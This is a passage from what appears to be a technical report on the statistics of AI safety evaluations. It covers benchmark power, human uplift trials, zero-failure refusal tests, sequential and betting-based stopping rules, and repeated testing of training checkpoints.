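Comparing a model with a reference model takes even more questions, because both scores contain error. According to Sabr Research's *Power Analysis for Benchmark Design*, a 198-question benchmark has 80% power only if the models are at least about 14 points apart. With 500 questions, the gap must be at least about 9 points. These figures assume scores near 50% and ignore the benefit of giving both models the same questions. When the models share questions, only those that one model gets right and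 the other gets wrong help show which is better. Miller gives an example in which detecting a three-point difference takes 969 shared questions, and suggests that new benchmarks have at least 1,000.

The same arithmetic applies to the non-inferiority test with a five-point margin. For an equally capable model to pass 80% of the time, each model would have to answer about 1,200 questions if the two models were given separate sets of questions. If both answered the same questions and disagreed on 15% of them, about 370 would be enough.

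### When each data point is a person

Many company thresholds concern how much a model helps people, which an uplift trial measures more directly than a list of questions does. But the trial's sample size is the number of participants, each of whom may need hours or weeks to finish the task. Some trials, such as Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4, have therefore had only 8 to 10 people per group.

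Suppose eight people attempt a task with a model and eight without, and three of the first group succeed but none of the second. If the model made no difference and three of the 16 were going to succeed anyway, all three would land in the first group 10% of the time, so the result is not significant at the 5% level. Four successes to none would be significant, and that is also the minimum needed with ten people per group. If the model raised the success rate from zero to 20%, a trial with eight people per group would detect this about 6% of the time, and one with ten per group about 12%.

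Detection is even harder when some people succeed without help. The table is based on an assumed 10% success rate without help and a one-sided exact test at the 5% level.

| People per group | Success rate with the model that gives the trial 80% power |
|---|---|
| 8 | about 79% |
| 10 | about 68% |
| 55 | about 31% |
| 76 | about 27% |
| 300 | about 17% |

A trial with ten people per group would probably miss a model that made novices five times as likely to succeed. Grading participants' work on a scale provides more information about each person, but ten per group is still too few. At 80% power, the smallest difference such a trial can detect is about 1.3 standard deviations, which means the average person with the model outperforms about 90% of those without it.

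Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 researchers who had run uplift trials and discussed 16 studies with them. The samples ranged from fewer than 20 people to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110, or 55 per group in a trial with two equal groups.

Giving each person more tasks cannot replace recruiting more people, because one person's answers are correlated, as are answers to questions about one laboratory procedure. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of biology tasks done on a computer, ten people without scientific backgrounds answered several sets of questions over two months, while 47 people with technical backgrounds typically did one programming task each. Novices with a model were about four times as accurate as those without, an effect large enough for a small study to detect.

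### What the larger trials found

The largest published trial of laboratory work took place in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 novices up to 39 four-hour sessions to complete tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use leading AI models. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

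The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. Active Site, which ran the trial, says in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". That is fair if "large" means fivefold, but if a framework set its threshold at a doubling, the trial could not show that the models fall below it.

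The trial's planners assumed that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would succeed, which would have given the trial about 90% power. So few people succeeded that the trial had only 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% power to detect a tripling. Ruling out a doubling of a 6% success rate would take roughly 400 people per group, even if the models gave no help.

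Hong and colleagues recovered some information by looking at partial progress. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps they monitored. Using a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this pooled analysis after the trial, which makes it weaker evidence than the planned one. A future trial could get more statistical power from the same number of people by making graded progress its main planned outcome.

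Some trials are far smaller. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with ten participants in total. The pilot could test whether such a study was practical, but it had little chance of detecting an effect unless the effect was very large.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger Amazon study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attack planning. One group of novices planned with a model, a second planned without it, and a third wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model on a second day. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. The study confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons.

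The third group allows people to be compared with themselves, which removes the differences between people and so increases power. But no group revised its plans without the model, so some of the improvement on the second day may have come from the extra time to work on the plans.

A null result also applies only to the routes and models tested. A researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that finding no uplift on one route to a weapon does not rule out uplift on others. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalysed the transcripts of the 2025 trial and found that the models often gave incorrect advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice on the same work, so an interval calculated for mid-2025 models probably understates what people could do with current ones.

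### The 0.005 significance level

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, published in May 2026, recommends that researchers making a new claim about AI's effects require a p-value below 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. The p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the AI made no difference. The paper recommends the stricter level because the field is young, researchers can analyse data in many ways, and decisions depend on the results. It allows a looser level for direct replications and for trials that have plans registered in advance and more than 1,000 people per group.

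The guidelines also recommend planning for effects of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when nobody has a better estimate. To detect effects of that size at the 0.005 level with 80% power, a trial needs roughly 170 to 300 people per group, more than most uplift trials have had.

In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that overlooking a model that helps someone cause a catastrophe is worse than a false alarm, so trials of harmful uplift should keep the 0.05 level and aim for 95% power. To detect an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, such a trial needs about 165 people per group. A trial at the 0.005 level with 80% power needs about the same number, but it would miss the effect 20% of the time instead of 5%.

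Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a fivefold increase in the success rate as an example of the smallest uplift worth detecting. Detecting this with 95% power, using a one-sided test at the 0.05 level, takes about 30 people per group if 10% succeed without the model, but about 440 if only 1% do.

Vaccaro and colleagues also want lenient corrections for multiple tests. A study like Amazon's, with four kinds of weapon and two kinds of uplift, makes at least eight comparisons. If the model gave no help at all and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 34% chance that at least one was significant at the 0.05 level. Dividing the significance level by eight would bring that chance below 5% but make real uplift easier to miss, so they recommend reporting p-values both with and without the correction.

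The significance level matters less to a regulator than the claim being tested. If a company has to add safeguards only when a trial shows uplift, a 0.005 level will let dangerous models through more often than the usual 0.05. In the 2025 laboratory trial, for example, people with AI who attended nearly all the sessions were more likely to succeed at growing cells (p = 0.025), which meets the 0.05 level but not 0.005. If the company instead has to show that uplift is below a limit, a 0.005 level makes it less likely that a model above the limit will be cleared. The guidelines and Vaccaro and colleagues both suggest equivalence tests for claims of little or no effect.

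### No failures in 300 trials

A test that finds no failures raises a different problem. Suppose evaluators send a model 300 dangerous requests and it refuses every one. As with a score of 0 out of 20, the usual formula gives a misleading standard error of zero.

If the true failure rate is p and the requests are unrelated, the chance of seeing no failures in n requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

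upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a system passes all n trials, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three. For 300 trials without a failure, the bound is 1%. A single failure would raise it to about 1.6%, and the evaluators would then need about 470 trials in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 1%.

For moderate limits, the rule requires few trials. To show that a model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, the limit in xAI's framework, 59 consecutive refusals would be enough. But a test that allows no failures has low power for models only slightly better than the limit. With a limit of 1%, a model that fails 0.5% of the time would complete 300 requests without a failure only about 22% of the time, and one that fails 0.1% of the time would do so about 74% of the time.

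### Clean results for common and rare harms

Kaur asks how far a clean result should change an evaluator's mind. The calculation compares a dangerous model, which produces harmful output at some rate p, with an acceptable one that does so half as often. A clean result on n prompts multiplies the odds that the model is the dangerous one by

( (1 − p) ÷ (1 − p/2) )ⁿ ≈ e^(−np/2)

In the earlier example of Kaur's cost-based rule, these odds must fall by a factor of 100. The table shows how many clean prompts this takes and how far the odds would fall after a clean result on 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests.

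| Harm rate of the dangerous model | Clean prompts for a 100-fold reduction in the odds | Reduction from 520 clean prompts | Chance that the dangerous model has a clean result on 520 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 915 | 14-fold | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,204 | 1.3-fold | 59% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 92,097 | 1.03-fold | 95% |

For a harm that occurs once in 100 prompts, a clean result on a 520-prompt benchmark is strong evidence of safety. Even one harmful output would be reassuring, since a dangerous model would produce about five on average. The same clean result is almost no evidence of safety if the harm occurs once in 10,000 prompts, because a safe model and a dangerous one would both probably produce it. At that rate, one harmful output would nearly double the odds that the model is dangerous.

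The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed had 2,100 prompts, enough for the first row of the table but not the second. If 100,000 prompts is the practical maximum, a clean result cannot halve the odds for harms rarer than about 1 in 72,000. Kaur does not say which harms are that rare, and nobody has good measurements. But a model that failed once in 72,000 dangerous requests would give about 14 harmful answers per million such requests.

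These numbers depend on what counts as acceptable. If the acceptable model never produced harmful output, a clean result would be stronger evidence, and the evaluators would need about half as many prompts. Existing benchmarks would still be too small for rare harms, because they currently fall short by a factor of ten or more.

### When the prompts are related

Kaur's calculation and the rule of three assume that the prompts are independent. Test writers often break this assumption by making many prompts from a few templates.

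Suppose the 300 prompts are ten versions each of 30 templates, and the model's true failure rate is 1%. If the prompts were independent, the chance of a clean result would be 5%. For cases like this, Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary between templates. Under that model, the chance is about 12% if the correlation within a template is 0.1 and 41% if it is 0.5. If all ten versions of a template always had the same outcome, the test would amount to 30 trials. The chance of a clean result would then be 74%, and the upper bound on the failure rate would be nearly 10% instead of 1%.

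Under the same model, Kaur's figure of 915 prompts rises to about 1,300 at a correlation of 0.1 and about 3,100 at 0.5. The requirements for rarer harms grow in the same proportion. Kaur's figures are therefore minimums for any benchmark built from templates. This strengthens the finding that small benchmarks reveal little about rare harms, and it means that a benchmark that looks large enough for common harms may be too small.

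Evaluators can't measure the correlation from a clean result, because every outcome is the same. They have to estimate it from other models that failed on these prompts, or assume a high value to be safe.

Sampling several answers to each prompt causes similar confusion. Kaur cites Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. With each prompt counted once, the 95% interval for the failure rate runs from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card did not report what share of the 1,640 responses were harmful, which is the rate users would experience.

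A better test can provide more evidence than a longer one. Kaur gives the hypothetical example of a team of skilled attackers who would break a dangerous model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the team fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall ninefold, as much as they would after about 4,400 clean prompts for a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. The whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it includes, because the attackers learn from each attempt. To know that the team's success rate against dangerous models is 90%, evaluators would have to try the same methods on a model known to be dangerous. Kaur found that developers often build such models but almost never publish the success rate.

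## Sequential testing

With a sequential test, evaluators don't have to guess a model's true score before choosing the number of questions. They check the results as they come in and stop once the answer is clear, which often takes far fewer questions than a fixed-length test. This is safe only if the stopping rule accounts for the repeated checks, because each one adds another chance of reaching the wrong result by luck.

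### Stopping at a convenient moment

Suppose the developer in the running example applies the 5% rule-out test after 100 questions and again after 200, stopping as soon as the model passes. If the true score is exactly 60%, each test has about a 5% chance of wrongly clearing the model. The model would pass both tests about 2% of the time, so the chance that it passes at least one is 5% + 5% − 2%, or 8%. With five evenly spaced tests, the chance rises to about 13%, and with ten, to about 17%. A developer who could keep adding questions and retesting indefinitely would be certain to clear the model eventually.

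Optional stopping means deciding when to end a test based on its results so far. Each calculation along the way is correct for a test whose end point was fixed in advance, but not for one that can stop early because of the result. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated studies of two groups with no real difference between them. Checking up to 100 times and stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 produced a false positive in 37.6% of the studies.

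Leaderboards have the same problem, because people consult them while tests are still running. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six equally accurate models answering 2,000 questions and checked the ranking 200 times. Two standard methods with a nominal 5% error rate produced at least one false statement in 30% and 51% of runs. With a single planned check, both did so in less than 4% of runs.

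### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

Abraham Wald published the classic solution in 1945, for quality control. It compares two specific values. In the running example these could be 60%, the threshold, and 50%, a score comfortably below it. With a 5% error rate each way, the test works as follows:

1. Start a running total at zero.
2. For each correct answer, add ln(0.60 ÷ 0.50), which is 0.182.
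3. For each wrong answer, add ln(0.40 ÷ 0.50), which is −0.223.
4. Stop and require safeguards if the total reaches ln(0.95 ÷ 0.05), which is 2.94. Stop and clear the model if it reaches −2.94. Otherwise, ask another question.

The total is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. When it reaches 2.94, the answers so far are 19 times as probable from a model at 60% as from one at 50%.

The test's average length is the average final total divided by the average change per question. If the true score is 60%, each question adds an average of 0.6 × 0.182 − 0.4 × 0.223, or about 0.020. The total ends at +2.94 in 95% of tests and at −2.94 in the other 5%, so the average final total is 2.65. Dividing 2.65 by 0.020 gives about 130 questions, compared with 265 for a fixed test with the same error rates.

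| True score | Average number of questions | Chance of clearance |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 29 | over 99% |
| 40% | 48 | over 99% |
| 50% | 130 | 95% |
| 55% | 213 | 50% |
| 57% | 194 | 24% |
| 60% | 130 | 5% |
| 70% | 49 | under 1% |

These figures assume that the questions are independent and ignore the small overshoot past the boundary on the last question, so real tests run slightly longer. With 114 right answers and 86 wrong, the model in the running example would have a total of about +1.6, which favours 60% but not by enough for the evaluators to stop.

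Early stopping also distorts the score. A test that clears a model at question 50 always ends with 20 correct answers, or 40%, even if the model's true score is 50%. Anyone who reports such a score should also report the stopping rule.

### Planned looks and error spending

Evaluators usually run questions in batches, so checking after every answer may be impractical. A group-sequential design checks the results at a few planned points, called looks, and uses stricter cut-offs to compensate for the repeated checks. Pocock's version uses the same significance level at every look, which for two looks is about 3% instead of 5%. The developer would clear the model if it got 50 or fewer of the first 100 questions right, or 106 or fewer of all 200. A single look at the end would allow 108, so the option to stop halfway lowers the final cut-off by two questions.

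The O'Brien–Fleming version is much stricter at the first look. It tests at about the 0.9% level then and the 4.7% level at the second look, so early clearance is rare but the final cut-off is almost unchanged.

Error spending makes these designs more flexible. Evaluators fix a schedule for using the 5% error allowance, such as 1% by the halfway point and the rest by the end. They can then move or add looks, as long as the timing does not depend on the results, because all looks share the same 5%. Once they have used all of it, they cannot add more questions and test again.

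### Bets against a hypothesis

A newer family of methods doesn't require planning the looks in advance. These methods work like a gambler who doubts that the model's true score is 60% or more. The gambler starts with $1 and bets on wrong answers, at odds that would be fair if the true score were exactly 60%. In one version, the money is multiplied by 1.25 after each wrong answer and by 0.833 after each correct one. At a true score of 60%, the average factor is 0.4 × 1.25 + 0.6 × 0.833, which is 1, so the gambler gains nothing on average. At higher true scores, the gambler tends to lose. A large fortune is therefore evidence that the true score is below 60%.

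The gambler's money at any point is an e-value. Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits how often it can mislead. If the hypothesis is true, then

P(the money ever reaches 1 ÷ α) ≤ α

For α = 5%, the target is $20. If the gambler had more than a one in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, a plan to quit at that point would be worth more than $1 on average, which a fair game does not allow. This limit holds over the whole test, so evaluators can check the results after each question and stop whenever they like. In Patra and Jha's simulation, a procedure of this kind gave 2.2% false positives over the 100 looks.

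With 86 wrong answers and 114 correct ones, the gambler in the running example would have about 20 cents left. Even the best fixed bet, chosen with hindsight, would have turned $1 into $1.45. The score of 57% falls far short of clearance under this rule.

A confidence sequence extends the idea to intervals. Evaluators run a separate bet against every possible true score and keep the scores for which the gambler has never reached $20. At least 95% of the time, the resulting range contains the true score at every look. This range is wider than an ordinary interval. For 114 correct answers out of 200, one common version gives about 45% to 68%, compared with 50% to 64% for an ordinary interval. In *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026), sampling continues until the whole interval lies on one side of the limit, a stopping rule that would also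 suit a danger threshold.

*Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) separates the validity of such a test from its efficiency. A gambler who never bets keeps $1 forever, so the test never clears an unsafe model, but it has no chance of clearing a safe one either. The bet described above makes money in the long run only if the true score is below about 55%. Khosravi and Huo avoid guessing the right stake by splitting the money among five gamblers, who risk between 3% and 50% of their money on each question.

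### How the methods are related

The gambler's money in this example is the reciprocal of Wald's likelihood ratio, so the two tests use the same evidence. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (Brannath and Fischer, 2026) points out that a likelihood-ratio bet is Wald's test without the boundary for accepting the hypothesis. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) builds a betting test for the reliability of AI agents and recovers Wald's test exactly when the bet is the best one for the stated alternative.

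Brannath and Fischer also link e-values to adaptive designs, which let researchers change the rest of a clinical trial after an interim look. Suppose the developer planned 200 questions with a cut-off of 108, and the model gets 57 of the first 100 right. It will pass only if it gets 51 or fewer of the remaining 100 right, which a model with a true score of 60% would do about 4.2% of the time. The developer may replace the second half with any other test that a model with a true score of 60% would pass no more than 4.2% of the time. For example, if the new test had about 1,800 new questions, a model with a true score of 57% would pass about 80% of the time.

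In betting terms, the first half turned $1 into about 85 cents (4.2% divided by 5%), and the second half has to turn that into $20. Brannath and Fischer prove that every adaptive design of this type can be written as a series of such bets, and that every test built from successive bets can be written as an adaptive design.

Adaptive designs and betting tests differ mainly in how they use the 5% error allowance. Adaptive designs aim to use all of it, which gives them more power when a study has only a few stages. Betting tests often leave some unused. In Khosravi and Huo's simulation of six equal models, their method was wrong in only 1.6% of runs. The advantage of betting tests is that evaluators who finish with $8 can report that figure, and someone else can continue the bet months later with new questions.

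### Savings on language models

When a model is far from the decision point, most of the questions in a fixed test are unnecessary. In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) applied Pocock's method to results from 206 models that process images and text. Under one rule, they dropped models that scored below 60 points and tested the rest until the interval extended no more than two points either side of the score. On average this took 30% of the full set of questions, compared with 50% without the 60-point threshold.

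Khosravi and Huo used published results for 395 language models on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark. Their method could use 6.2% of the full evaluation to establish whether each model was in the top three, because most models were far from third place.

Some methods also choose which questions to mark. *CELEUS* (2026) describes one that picks the most informative questions, predicts the results of the rest and corrects for errors in the predictions. It reached a target precision with 54% to 62% fewer marked answers than other methods. The model still has to answer every question beforehand, so the method reduces only the marking, which matters most when experts do it. However, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) found in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* that choosing questions at random sometimes worked better than more elaborate rules.

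*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports the largest savings. Its software, optstop, stops a test when the estimate is precise enough or has stopped improving. In nine trials that each planned about 200 questions with ten answers per question, optstop cut the number of answers by 57% to 97% and changed the score by an average of 0.6 points. Nine-tenths of the planned answers were repeats, which add little precision, and Pilditch expects smaller savings from designs with fewer repeats.

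The method behind these savings does not cap the rate of false clearances. The software uses Bayesian intervals, and Pilditch cites the principle that a Bayesian conclusion depends on the data and the prior, regardless of why testing stopped. This is correct about belief, but a regulator may also care how often the procedure would clear a dangerous model. Suppose a developer treats all true scores as equally plausible and stops once there is a 95% probability that the score is below 60%. With five looks, this procedure would clear a model at exactly 60% about 13% of the time, as would the ordinary test.

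Optstop gives developers less room for this, because it decides when to stop testing based on the width of the interval, not the verdict. But Pilditch says that the guarantee concerns width. In one simulation, nominal 94% intervals contained the true score only about 80% of the time. The software is good for deciding how much testing is worth paying for, but a legal clearance would need a separate limit on errors.

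### Why close cases save least

Arviv and colleagues also compared 1,000 pairs of leading models. When two models were more than two points apart, early stopping usually saved at least 60% of the questions. For pairs less than 1.2 points apart, the test typically used the whole dataset without reaching a verdict. Halfway through MMLU, Khosravi and Huo's method could rank 91% of the pairs among twenty models spread across the leaderboard, but only 50% among the top twenty. On two other benchmarks, the figure for the top twenty was 2% or less. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers on efficient evaluation, likewise concludes that models with similar scores may require almost the full benchmark.

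Testing a model near the threshold takes many questions because each answer is almost as probable at the threshold as at the model's true score. According to a formula in Polson and colleagues, the number of questions a likelihood-ratio bet needs is approximately the logarithm of the target divided by the average growth per question. With a threshold of 60%, even a gambler who chooses the best possible stake needs about 150 questions to reach $20 if the true score is 50%, 580 if it is 55%, 1,600 if it is 57% and 14,400 if it is 59%. If the true score is exactly 60%, a test that continues until the confidence sequence excludes the threshold has at least a 95% chance of never ending.

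Wald's test avoids this problem with an indifference zone, which is the gap between the two values it compares. *Token Complexity of Certifying Stochastic-Oracle Reliability* (2026) states that, in certifying reliability, the error rate is guaranteed to stay below its limit when the true value is at or beyond either edge of the zone. The guarantee does not cover values inside the zone, so evaluators should choose edges between which they could accept either verdict. A narrower zone requires more questions. Comparing 60% with 58% instead of 50% raises the average from about 130 questions to about 3,200 when the true value is at either edge, and to about 5,200 when it is midway between them.

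The developer must fix the zone before the test because the choice of zone can decide the outcome. Suppose a model gets 1,140 of 2,000 questions right, which is again 57%. If the test compares 60% with 57%, the total is about −3.7 and the model passes. If it compares 60% with 50%, the total is about +16, far past the boundary for requiring safeguards. Both calculations are valid, so a developer who could choose the zone after the test would choose the one that lets the model pass.

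The test also needs a maximum length. If the true score is 55%, Wald's test will run past the 265 questions of the fixed test about 27% of the time, and past about 560 questions 5% of the time. A rule could stop the test at 400 questions and require safeguards if the total is still between the boundaries. This cannot increase false clearances, but it will produce more false alarms. Clearing undecided models would have the opposite effect.

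### Related questions and fixed pools

Wald's test assumes that answers to different questions are independent. If the questions come in groups of five with the design effect of 2.2 from the laboratory example, the test's error rate rises from 5% to roughly 20%, because a few unfamiliar procedures can push the total over a boundary. Arviv and colleagues also list independence as an assumption of their method.

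Betting tests tolerate more dependence between trials. Bhardwaj and colleagues explain that such a test requires an assumption only about the average result of the next trial, given all earlier results. Related questions can still violate this assumption, because two wrong answers about a procedure make a third more likely. Evaluators can fix this by placing one bet per procedure, on the model's average score across all five questions. Evidence then accumulates by procedure, so the test needs many procedures before it can stop.

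Many tests draw on a fixed pool of questions. A developer who put the hardest ones first could stop early with a low score, so Khosravi and Huo require a random order, drawn before the test from a recorded seed. Optstop also needs a random order, but the testing software it works with does not shuffle questions by default.

A pool of questions can also run out. Sequential methods for fixed pools usually estimate only benchmark accuracy. To estimate the true score, *CELEUS* adds a correction that depends on the pool's total size. If the correction gets half of a 5% error budget, it widens the interval by about 10 points on each side for a pool of 200 questions and about 3 points for 2,000. With 200 questions, no stopping rule could then clear a model that scores 57%, even after the model had answered every question.

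### Who holds the stopping rule

After scoring 57% on 200 questions and failing the rule-out test, a developer may want to order 200 more. Applying the usual 5% cut-off to all 400 answers would be a second look at the data, so the chance of falsely clearing a model at the threshold is again about 8%. A betting test allows the extra questions, but the developer has to keep betting with the 20 cents left from the first round.

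A developer may be tempted to abandon that bet and start a new one with $1. One who tried this ten times on fresh questions and reported only the best attempt could have up to a 40% chance of clearing a model at the threshold. No formula can detect the unreported attempts, so a regulator would need a record of every test the developer started, including those it stopped early. Ling and colleagues also recommend complete logs, because nobody can reproduce a staged evaluation without them.

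The developer is also a poor choice to apply the rule, since it pays for the safeguards if the model fails. It could instead file the boundaries or bets, the indifference zone, the maximum number of questions and the default verdict before the test begins. An outside evaluator could then randomize the order of the questions and withhold the running total until the test ends. The filing should name the exact version of the model, because results from one version are not evidence about the next.

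## Repeated testing of training checkpoints

Before release, a developer may test dozens of versions of the same model. It saves the model at intervals during training and can run the same dangerous-capability test on each saved version, or checkpoint. Any one of those scores can land on the wrong side of the threshold by chance, either above or below it.

### Why developers test before training ends

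A company that tested only the finished model might learn after months of training that it needed safeguards it had not built. When Google DeepMind (2024) introduced its safety framework, it planned to run "early warning evaluations" often enough to know when a model was approaching a critical capability level. The EU Code's trigger points serve a similar purpose. Developers also test checkpoints for engineering reasons, such as checking whether a change to the training data helped and deciding which version to keep.

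Stopping rules for repeated tests of one fixed model don't carry over to training checkpoints. They rely on each answer adding to the evidence about a single true score, but the true score changes during training. Suppose it rises steadily from 50% to 62% over 20 checkpoints, and each checkpoint answers 200 new questions. Pooling all 4,000 answers gives a score of about 56%, with a 95% interval from 54.5% to 57.5%. The whole interval is below the 60% threshold, even though the final checkpoint's true score is above it.

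### Two errors over 20 tests

In the simplest case, the model's true score no longer changes between checkpoints. Suppose the developer in the running example tests 20 checkpoints, each on a separate set of 200 questions, and compares each score directly with 60%.

If the true score stays at 55%, each test has about a 9% chance of producing a score of 60% or more. The chance that none of the 20 tests does so is 0.91^20, so the developer has about an 84% chance of seeing at least one false alarm. Statisticians call the chance of at least one false positive in a set of tests the family-wise error rate.

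If the true score is steady at 65%, each test has about a 6% chance of a score below 60%, and at least one of the 20 will fall below about 71% of the time. This does little harm if every result counts, because the other scores will nearly all be above the threshold. But a developer that may choose which version to report could usually present a passing score for a model five points over the threshold.

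A rule-out test gives much better protection here. If a checkpoint passes only with 108 or fewer correct answers, the chance that at least one of the 20 passes is under 2% when their true score is 65%, but still about 64% when it is exactly 60%.

### What the usual corrections protect against

Researchers who run many tests usually correct for the number of tests, as in drug trials that measure several outcomes. The Bonferroni correction divides the limit on the chance of any false positive by the number of tests, so a 5% limit over 20 tests becomes 0.25% for each. Holm's method ranks the results from strongest to weakest and applies a limit of 5% ÷ 20 to the strongest, 5% ÷ 19 to the next and so on, stopping at the first that fails. Methods that control the false discovery rate limit the expected share of false positives among the positive results, which is a looser standard.

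If a "positive" is a finding that the model has reached the threshold, all of these corrections reduce false alarms by requiring a higher score before anyone acts. The table shows the drawbacks of this.

| Rule for each of 20 tests | Lowest score that raises an alarm | At least one false alarm, model steady at 55% | One test misses a model at 65% | One test misses a model at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
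| Bare comparison | 120 of 200 (60%) | 84% | 6% | 0.1% |
| 5% false-alarm limit per test | 132 (66%) | 2% | 59% | 10% |
| Bonferroni, 5% over all tests | 140 (70%) | under 0.1% | 92% | 47% |

For a model just below 60%, the correction cuts the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 tests from about 62% under the second rule to about 4% under the third. But any single test now misses a model at 65% more than nine times in ten. Holm's method and the standard method for the false discovery rate don't help detect the first crossing, because when only one checkpoint stands out, both hold it to the same 0.25% significance level as Bonferroni. The false discovery rate method becomes less strict only once many checkpoints have high scores. With ten of them, a score of about 67% would be enough.

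The trade is easiest to accept while the model is still in training, has no outside users and will soon be tested again, especially if an alarm would halt an expensive run. Even then, later tests offer limited protection. If a model reaches 65% at the tenth checkpoint and stays there, there is about a 41% chance that all 11 remaining tests will miss it under the Bonferroni rule. The correction is hard to justify at the last test before release, because no later test can catch a miss. It is appropriate if a regulator searches 20 old results for one that would support a fine, since a penalty calls for clear evidence.

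The same arithmetic can also guard against false clearance. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection*, treat the choice among several configurations of a trained model as a set of hypothesis tests. Each test's null hypothesis is that the configuration's risk is too high, so correcting for multiple tests limits the chance of approving an unsafe one. If a developer may release any of 20 checkpoints that passes, a Bonferroni correction would lower the rule-out cut-off from 108 correct answers to 99, but a checkpoint with a true score of 50% would then pass 47% of the time instead of 89%.

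### Why errors persist from one checkpoint to the next

Few developers can afford 20 separate sets of expert-written questions, so they usually give every checkpoint the same test. If the 200 questions happen to be harder than average for the model, they remain so at each checkpoint.

Suppose again that a third of the variance comes from inconsistent answers and the rest from the choice of questions. If all 20 tests use the same questions, the chance that a model steady at 55% crosses 60% at least once falls from 84% to about 38%, and the chance that a model steady at 65% dips below 60% falls from 71% to about 29%. However, the errors tend to repeat. After one false alarm at 55%, the next test has about a 43% chance of giving another, compared with 9% if it used new questions. Waiting for two high scores in a row therefore gives much less protection against false alarms when both scores come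 from the same questions.

Persistent error is most dangerous when it hides that a model has crossed the threshold. If the choice of questions lowers the model's scores by four points, they will average below 60% until its true score reaches 64%. A reader might mistake 20 consistent scores for 20 independent pieces of evidence, although they share most of their error.

Related models also tend to get the same questions right. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) compared successive versions of two families of language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and found no reliable change on 79% of the questions for Llama and 72% for Qwen. Neighbouring checkpoints in one training run are probably more alike than these versions. Where the versions' results did change, gains and losses mostly offset each other, so the overall score can stay steady even when a model gains new abilities.

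### Choosing the version with the best score

Reporting only the lowest-scoring checkpoint adds a further error, even when each test is unbiased. If 20 checkpoints all have a true score of 65% and are tested independently, the lowest score will average about 58.7%, which understates that checkpoint's ability by more than six points.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, study the mirror image of this problem, the "winner's curse" on leaderboards, where the top score tends to be too high. For a group of equally good models they derive

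expected error of the selected score ≈ δ ÷ √n

where n is the number of questions and δ grows with the number of candidates and the noise in each answer. For the 20 checkpoints, δ is about 0.89. Dividing by √200 gives 0.063, or 6.3 points. Reducing the error to one point would take about 7,900 questions per checkpoint.

Xu and colleagues' correction repeatedly draws a smaller sample of questions from the test, ranks the models again and measures how far the new winner's score on the sample exceeds its score on the full test. It then scales down the average excess because the full test has more questions. Each draw keeps all the models' answers to a question together, so the method accounts for the models having answered the same questions. Across 14 benchmarks, Xu and colleagues estimated that the top scores were 0.09 to 3.86 points too high. To check the method, they ranked models on half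 the questions and scored them on the other half. The correction cut the average error in the top score from 2.38 points to 0.73. The same calculation could correct the lowest score in a series of checkpoints if the developer kept every answer from each checkpoint.

Two experiments from 2026 measured how much of a selected checkpoint's advantage remains on new material. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, used 75 training runs, each with 10 to 31 checkpoints, on mathematics and common-sense questions. They picked the checkpoint that was most accurate on half of the test questions, compared it with the final checkpoint on both halves, and repeated this for 200 random splits of each test.

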